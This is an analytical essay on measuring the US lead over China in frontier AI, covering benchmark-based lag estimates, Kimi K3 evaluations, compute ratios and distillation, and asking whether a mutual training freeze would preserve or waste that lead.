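# Whether the US lead in AI is growing or shrinking, and whether a freeze would serve American interests

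## The question and the terms it needs

Almost all the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States and China. The American companies are ahead by about seven months, according to estimates relied on by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. During 2026, a growing number of people inside those companies argued that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe, and that development should slow down. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump responded that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

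That answer assumes the lead will last if nobody stops. A leader who persuades its rival to join a freeze today keeps roughly its current lead, while one who carries on gets whatever lead it turns out to have in two or five years. The leader has reason to race if its lead would grow, but if the rival is catching up, a freeze preserves an advantage the leader would otherwise lose. So a country that is ahead but losing ground has a selfish reason to want a freeze, apart from any worry about safety.

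In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua presented this reasoning as an accusation, saying that those who are ahead, and find it harder to stay ahead, "want everyone else to slow down". He added that he didn't expect any company to slow down itself. Whether or not he is right about American motives, the reasoning could still be good advice for Washington. Whether it is depends on several facts and forecasts, and on words that people in this debate use loosely.

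### What the two countries are competing over

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. The long first stage of training is called pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model for particular kinds of work. Inference is running the finished model for users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so last year's frontier models usually no longer qualify.

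All of this takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. A chip can be used for only one of these at a time. Engineers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats that total as a key determinant of what the model can do. The other big input is algorithms, the methods of training. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less compute.

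American companies design the most capable chips, and the US government uses export controls to limit China's access to them and to the machines that make them. These controls have gaps. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, describes chips smuggled into China and Chinese companies training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The companies can train models there because US law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it is not a neutral source.

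The same paper objects to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the answers as training data. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation is one part of spillover, which is all the knowledge a follower gains from the leader's progress. A follower can also read published research, buy last year's training data at a fraction of the original price, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

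The main American developers, with their models in parentheses, are OpenAI (GPT), led by Sam Altman; Anthropic (Claude), led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind (Gemini), led by Demis Hassabis; Elon Musk's xAI; and Meta. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate progress at the frontier. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), ByteDance and MiniMax. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, made many Americans start to worry. Until then, according to Lawfare, the United States had appeared comfortably ahead. Chinese developers have often released their models as open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights and run the model.

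### The size of a lead and its trend

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that people talk about leading in AI without saying on which capabilities, by how much, or for how long. The complaint is fair, and a definition answers part of it. A country's lead is the time between when it reached its rival's current level of capability and when the rival did. If a Chinese model in June matches what an American model could do the previous December, the lead is six months.

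The trend of the lead is a separate quantity: whether the lead will grow or shrink if neither country stops. Write *t* for the date at which the follower reaches some level of capability and τ(*t*) for the earlier date at which the leader reached that same level. The lead is then

L(*t*) = *t* − τ(*t*),

and its rate of change is 1 − dτ/d*t*. The term dτ/d*t* is the follower's speed along the road the leader has already travelled: how many months of the leader's past progress the follower covers in one month. Above one, the lead shrinks. Below one, it grows. The size of L doesn't enter into it.

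The size of a lead does not determine whether it is growing or shrinking. For example, a hypothetical Leader A might start 24 months ahead of a fast follower, while Leader B starts 3 months ahead of a slow one.

| | Leader A | Leader B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in January 2030 | 24 months | 3 months |
| Months of the leader's progress that the follower covers in a year | 18 | 6 |
| Lead in January 2031 | 18 months | 9 months |
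| Lead in January 2032 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Lead in January 2034 | 0 months | 27 months |

In January 2030 Leader A is eight times as far ahead as Leader B, and Leader A is the one with a reason to want a freeze. Leader B, with its flimsy three months, does better by carrying on. The date that matters changes the picture too. If whatever makes a lead valuable happens in early 2030, the trend has had no time to work and both leaders can more or less ignore it. If it happens in 2034, the trend is nearly everything. (The example also holds each follower's speed constant for four years, which no real follower would oblige anyone by doing.)

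Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, measured in months, from the capability gap, the distance between two models on some scale of ability. The two can move in opposite directions. If a leader gains 10 points a year on a test and is 12 months ahead, the gap is 10 points. If progress later speeds up to 30 points a year and the lead falls to 6 months, the gap is 15 points. The lead has halved in months but grown by half in points.

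A country can also lead in more than one thing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, distinguishes the American lead in research and development from the lead in compute, and considers the compute lead far larger and more important. Compute is used to make better models, so a lead in compute might predict where the lead in models is heading, but the two need to be measured separately.

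### Freezing, pacing, and who does it

A freeze is a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's best. It is mutual if both the US and China stop, and unilateral if only one does. Confusing the two causes much of the wasted argument in this debate. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement that would also bind China, and an opponent keeps answering that America can't pause on its own. The campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to its statement quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

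The argument that a freeze would preserve a shrinking lead is an argument for a mutual freeze. If both countries comply, neither country's best model improves, and the lead in months stays the same. Under a unilateral freeze the follower keeps going, so the relevant measure is catch-up time, or how long the follower needs to draw level with a leader that has stopped. Catch-up time is shorter than the lead if the follower moves faster than the leader did over the same stretch, but it may be longer if the follower depends on spillover, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan assumes a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to draw level, figures borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

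Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, and most of the industry figures who called for restraint in 2026 wanted this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute developers may use for it, while they keep selling their existing models. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, use a narrower meaning, which is slowing progress toward the point where AI does AI research by itself. For a sense of scale, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day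 wait before a new frontier model may work on its successor.

Pacing, too, can be done by one party or by many. The petition that made the word popular asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it by the end of July. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the petition does not ask for a stop or a pause. The signatories want an international effort because no single developer can risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) sums up the mood. The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei's plan starts with steps that one company can take, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies,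 and finally to coordination between governments, including China's.

Holding back finished models for longer before public release is a fourth kind of restraint. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. These distinctions matter because conclusions about one kind of restraint do not carry over to another. Showing that the United States could safely slow down alone does not show that it could safely stop alone, and neither finding would settle whether a mutual freeze would favour it.

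### What a freeze on training leaves moving

A freeze would ideally name the capability it forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states that preference but sets its limits in training compute. Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week. The draft prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train models that exist before the treaty takes effect.

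*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime of this type, in which states would ban training runs above a threshold, monitor the hardware, track AI chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the threshold. Inference on existing models would stay legal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate powers that a government may or may not have. A ban on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

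Much continues during a freeze, including the growth of chip stocks. Tracking where new chips go doesn't stop their production, and Gan's model has compute doubling every six months throughout the pause, which is again an assumption. Either country could then resume training with far more hardware than it had when it stopped. The longer the freeze lasted, the less time a breakout (a secret or open return to development by a party to the freeze) would need to reach the frozen frontier, even though the gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

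Algorithmic progress is harder to freeze. Researchers can find better methods with small experiments, and every improvement lowers the compute that a given capability requires, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable systems over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated what share of a catalogue of past innovations developers could have made under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. For this reason, the draft treaty restricts algorithmic research in a separate article, and a freeze without such an article would be much weaker.

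Adoption, the use of models by companies, armies and government agencies, can keep spreading for years after the last training run. Anthropic treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as fronts of the competition separate from model intelligence, and accepts that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by using them faster and more widely. Adoption also crosses borders. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that reportedly use Chinese models. A freeze on training would hold the lead in models where it is, but the US and China could still compete over the use of those models.

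### The judgements, in order

An analyst has to make six judgements to decide whether a freeze would serve American interests. Each depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake makes all the later ones unreliable.

1. **Size.** How far ahead is the United States now, in months, and on which capabilities?
2. **Trend.** If neither country stops, will that lead be larger or smaller at the date that matters, and how confident can anyone be about it?
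3. **Effect of a freeze.** How much of today's lead would a freeze preserve, given that chips, algorithms and adoption keep moving and that either side might cheat?
4. **Value of a lead.** What does a country gain by being six months ahead, or twenty-four? The answer turns largely on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution, and on whether reaching it first would give a country a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
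5. **Risk.** How likely is a catastrophe if both countries carry on, and how much would a freeze reduce that likelihood? A large enough risk could justify a freeze for a leader whose lead is growing.
6. **The rival's consent.** Would China agree, and keep to the agreement?

The last of these is in tension with the second. If China is closing the gap, Washington has a selfish reason to propose a freeze, but Beijing has an equally selfish reason to reject it, since it would be agreeing to stay behind just when it expected to catch up. A forecast that both governments believed would therefore tend to make one of them unwilling, whether it showed the US lead shrinking or growing. For both to sign, they would have to disagree about the trend, fear the same catastrophe, or find something else to trade.

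## Measuring how far ahead the United States is

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at zero to twelve months, though few exceed nine. The low estimates got the most press coverage. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Until then, according to Axios, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 3%. The estimates differ mostly because people tested different things and used different units, and much less because they disagree about how good the models are.

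### Estimates in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a series going back to 2023 that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The statistical method, item response theory, comes from school exams. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict all the scores at once. A good result on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than one on an easy benchmark, and models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests.

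Epoch measures China's lag on each day by taking the best Chinese model and finding the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The high dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. When the model data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

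A lag of this kind grows by one day every day until a Chinese developer sets a new national record, and then it drops at once. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, and the flagship models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released in November and December scored no higher. Five months without a new record add five months to the lag, even if Chinese researchers are making steady progress.

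The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives DeepSeek's December model an ECI score of 144.6, with an uncertainty interval from 141.0 to 147.2. The American frontier has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so seven months corresponds to eight or nine points, and the six-point interval to about five months. Some of that error presumably affects American and Chinese models alike and cancels out in the comparison, but probably not all of it.

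Converting points to months is imprecise even within Epoch AI's own figures. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by four months on average, and by eight points. At 14 to 15 points a year, eight points should take more than six months. The two measures differ because the frontier advances in jumps. A big American release widens the gap in points overnight, while the lag in months grows a day at a time. Point gaps from different editions of the index are also hard to compare. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI described seven points as similar to the distance from o3 to GPT-5, but in the table behind the US–China series that distance is about three.

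The American government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a simpler version of the same statistical model, in which model *i* solves task *j* with probability

p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*).

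Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The trend is based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. V4 was tested on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used questions that are not public.

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a difference of 460 multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap seems larger in these terms than when it is described as eight months.

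Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a slightly different gap, between open-weight and closed models, but both open-weight models in its July 2026 report were Chinese and the closed models it matched them with were American. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything except cyber security.

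### Estimates in per cent

The best-known small estimate of the US lead comes from Stanford University's AI Index. Its 2026 edition put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was rated 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

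That percentage means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings carry information, and they convert into a chance of winning a vote:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Excluding ties, users would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, that win rate would stay the same, but the percentage gap between the ratings would be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 instead, the gap would be 8.4%.

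A win rate of 56% is a real but modest edge. It reflects which answers users prefer, and many users presumably ask for things that both models do well. The Next Web compares the 2.7% gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the older figures were differences in scores on several benchmarks, so part of the apparent drop comes from the change of unit. On the Arena-style comparison between closed and open models, the closed models' lead grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

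Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between US and Chinese models using LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's latest figures, from 5 October. The gap was 15% earlier in the year, about 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives that figure for June and adds that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

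LiveBench has a true zero, so the gap between two scores can meaningfully be expressed as a percentage. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1, which is 3% lower. But the gap is larger if one counts what the models got wrong, because DeepSeek's 18.9 is 14% more than Anthropic's 16.6. The comparison also covers only one model from each country. Chinese developers held three of the top 15 places.

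### Kimi K3, by its maker's tests and by other people's

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old at the time. Taken at face value, these results mean that K3 trailed the best US models by days or not at all.

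Of the 35 tests, 24 covered vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a long series of actions by itself. None covered cyber security, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. The results support the claim that K3 writes code about as well as the American frontier models, but they can't support a claim about its general ability.

Tests from outside Moonshot gave widely varying results for the same model. The Arena result below is from Axios, and scaling01 calculated the lags for the other tests.

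| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third in the world | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | At least 7 months |

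Artificial Analysis ranks models on a weighted average of benchmarks. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, so scaling01 treats its index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The analyst calculated the ECI figure from the first few results, with an interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The figure fits the conversion from points to months fairly well. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest American model then known, scores about 161, which is about 5.5 points higher than the ECI figure, or four to five months ahead at 14 to 15 points a year.

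The lags in the table measure how long ago the United States was where China is now. The gap can also be measured forward, as the time China will take to reach today's American level. Using fitted trend lines, scaling01 estimated a backward lag of about six months and a forward lag of 11, with Chinese models matching Mythos Preview around March 2027. The forward lag shouldn't be listed with backward lags because it depends on a forecast of Chinese progress. Its 90% band runs from about nine to 14 months.

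The largest gap appeared in cyber security, which Moonshot's list left out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the launch. It included results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. At the most serious level, the model runs code of its choice on the target. K3 never reached that level in 41 tries, while the best American models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable of them finished six or seven times in ten.

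These were quick tests on a small set of tasks, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of the American models from helping with attacks. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which had reached only step 11, so Chinese cyber capability had improved in a month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the mismatch between K3's general and cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have seen few examples to copy. This is a guess, since nobody outside Moonshot has inspected the training data. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives most of the credit for K3 to talent, infrastructure and resources.

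By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Chinese model's standing therefore depended on whether it was measured in July or September.

### How the measurements mislead

A test can hardly distinguish between models that get nearly everything right. On the logistic curve that CAISI fits, a small difference in ability changes the score in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of tasks solved. That product is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.03 at 97%, so the same difference in ability changes the score about a ninth as much at 97%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but they scored 78% and 44% on PortBench, a private test in which models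 rewrite software in another programming language. Someone who wanted the gap to look small or large could pick the test that suited them and still report an accurate result. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, which is a decent protection against this.

Companies can also train their models for the tests they expect people to use. Distillation may have a similar effect. Neaher, in DW, compares it to studying to pass exams rather than to understand the subject. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. The gap between V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is five percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and 16 points on PortBench.

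Training for the public test would produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that DeepSeek did so. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 73% and 41% on those two tests, nearly the same as V4's 74% and 44%. PortBench is harder, so it separates strong models better. Some of the six-month difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's may come from easy tests rather than from training for them.

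Other errors exaggerate the American lead. UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. None of the estimates of China's lag accounts for price. A run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American lead would be smaller if it were measured by what a customer can get for a fixed budget rather than by what the best model can do, and on some tasks there might be no lead.

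A further problem is that all these lags count from the day a company released a model, and the company had the model before that. If *d* is the delay between having a model and releasing it, then

true lead = measured lead + *d*(US) − *d*(China).

ChinaTalk adds two months to the US lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. This is one analyst's judgement, but the dates for one important model give it some support. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outsiders got it six weeks later, on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller relative of Mythos, followed in June, 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos. A correction of one to three months looks reasonable once a few weeks are subtracted for Chinese developers'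 own testing. The correction could change quickly, because companies in either country can decide to hold models back for longer.

### The range, and whether it is moving

The tests that deserve the most weight cover many fields, account for how hard the questions are, and include questions that developers haven't seen. No estimate of the US lead meets all three criteria. CAISI's comes closest and puts the lead at eight months, but it assessed a model that K3 has since overtaken. The estimate of K3's ECI implies a lead of about five months. For autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months, based on comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5.

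Rougher estimates are similar. In November, Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, without explaining how he got that figure. A report by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts it at three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

The evidence on released models supports a US lead of about four to eight months in general capability, with six or seven as the best single guess. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models makes the range six to ten. The range is much wider for particular skills, since the United States had no lead in front-end coding in July and a large one in advanced hacking.

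The trend is harder to establish, though the lead did shrink over the longer period. Epoch put the lag at 14 months in May 2024, and its estimates have been shorter since. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on other people's data, also describes the gap narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months for open-weight models.

For 2025 and 2026 the series disagree. The gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's series shrinks at every reading, which makes it the best evidence that China is still catching up. But the series compares only the top scorer from each country on a single test where both now get more than 80%, and one DeepSeek release produced the drop to 3%. In late November Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. It had recently changed its method, so one can't compare that gap with July's either. UK AISI's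 estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the change rests on two recent models in one field, and the two ranges overlap. The newer estimate also came before there was any sign of whether Chinese models can repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The Decoder, by contrast, reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and observes that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index stayed roughly constant over the same period. After K3's launch, scaling01 fitted trend lines to two indexes and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis but never on the ECI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian noted in December that evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind, while people kept describing China as catching up.

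No series shows a trend since early 2025 that clearly stands out from its noise, but this doesn't show that the lead is stable. The broad estimates for 2026 differ by about three months, which suggests that any one of them could be off by a month or two. Two such estimates made a year apart could easily differ by two or three months through error alone. A lead shrinking by three months a year would therefore be very hard to tell from a steady one, and at that rate a seven-month lead would be gone in a little over two years.

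## Forecasting whether the lead will grow or shrink

The American lead has fluctuated too much since early 2025 to extrapolate from, so a forecast has to start from its causes. The United States has far more compute than China, export controls, and companies with enough revenue to keep buying chips. China has spillover from American models, including through distillation, as well as its own chip industry, plentiful electricity, and several ways of getting American chips. Researchers have tried to estimate the effect on the lead in months for only two of these factors, compute and distillation. Even for compute, published estimates of the American advantage range from fivefold to fiftyfold.

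### Counting the compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at about 16 to one. According to ChinaTalk, this compares the compute available to the top American developers with what the Chinese developers have, including what they rent abroad. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China, but he is comparing whole countries.

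Both figures can be right. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that many AI companies, and many users outside AI, share the chips in each country. If the ratio is seven between countries and 16 between leading developers, then the top American developers hold a share of their country's compute about 2.3 times as large as their Chinese rivals hold of theirs. The ratio between developers is the better guide to who will train the best model, since a developer can train only on chips it can get, while the ratio between countries is a better guide to how widely each could use AI.

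The ratio of US to Chinese chip production is higher still. Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which are ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives 50 to one for the two countries' production. China has much more compute than its production would suggest because so many of the chips its companies use are American.

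| United States to China | What the ratio compares | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | Countries, 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| 7 to 1 | Countries, November 2026 | Freedom Frequency |
| 10 to 1 | Countries, method not given | Astral Codex Ten |
| 11 to 1 | Countries, if Washington tightens controls on access | Anthropic |
| 16 to 1 | Leading developers, rented compute included | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
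| 25 to 1, then 50 to 1 | Nvidia's production and Huawei's, 2026 and 2027 | Anthropic |

People mix these up easily. 80,000 Hours gives the 16 as a ratio between the two countries, which would more than double Wang's figure.

Whether the lead grows depends less on the current ratio of American to Chinese compute than on whether that ratio is rising. Wang writes that the gap in compute continues to widen. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to stay the same size. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips, and the group tentatively estimated that export controls made compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, not far from the existing ratio of five to one.

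### From a ratio to months

Suppose that capability depends on compute and that compute grows at the same steady rate in both countries. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has to double it four times to reach the leader's present level, because 2⁴ = 16. The lead is the time those doublings take:

L = T × log₂ R,

where R is the compute ratio and T is the doubling time. By ChinaTalk's account, IFP looked at how capability has risen with compute in the past and concluded that a ratio of 16 should produce a lead of about 13 months. So T is 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months.

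IFP then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, or two doublings' worth. This matches 80,000 Hours' description of the same estimate, that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining lead is 6.5 months, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI has observed.

The match is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm either part of the estimate, because a 20-month advantage from compute, reduced by 13 months through distillation, would leave nearly the same lead. IFP based the distillation figure partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. In one experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.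 A small model learning mathematics from a large one is very different from a frontier developer copying its rivals in every field.

With those doubts in mind, the formula can be used to estimate how the gap would change if the ratio changed. The estimate depends on whether distillation shortens the gap by a fixed 6.5 months or by half. Both assumptions give the same result at a ratio of 16 to one.

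| Compute ratio | Lead without distillation | If distillation is worth 6.5 months | If distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 to 1 | 16.25 months | 9.75 months | 8.1 months |
| 64 to 1 | 19.5 months | 13 months | 9.75 months |

Doubling the American advantage would be an enormous industrial undertaking and would add 1.6 to 3.25 months to the lead. Halving it would shorten the lead by the same amount. If the advantage stays at a constant ratio, the lead stays constant too, however large the ratio is. Before accounting for distillation, the ratio would have to rise by about 24% a year for the lead to grow by a month a year.

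The doubling time, T, can change too. Doubling every 3.25 months is about thirteenfold growth in a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's model of a pause. IFP's conversion presumably counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If AI systems that help with AI research made progress twice as fast in both countries, T would halve, and a ratio of 16 would give a lead of 6.5 months before distillation instead of 13. The lead would shrink in months even though American models were just as far ahead in ability. If only American developers got the speed-up, the lead would grow.

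Money is the main reason to expect the ratio to keep rising. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a loop in which more chips make better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. In written testimony to a House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed the Chinese developers' shortage of compute on limited capital as well as on export controls. Lifting the controls would not close the gap at once, because many Chinese developers couldn't afford to match American purchases.

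### What Chinese developers learn from American ones

Distillation has become more valuable as training has changed. American developers have used up most of the text on the internet and rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and training strengthens the ones that work. This takes a lot of compute. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A developer that distils a finished model gets much of the result without repeating that trial and error, which may help explain why the large US advantage in compute has produced only a modest lead.

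Chinese distillation of US models is widespread. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times, and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry and that Beijing was encouraging it. Much of this work produces small, cheap models for particular jobs. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and that developers still need advanced chips.

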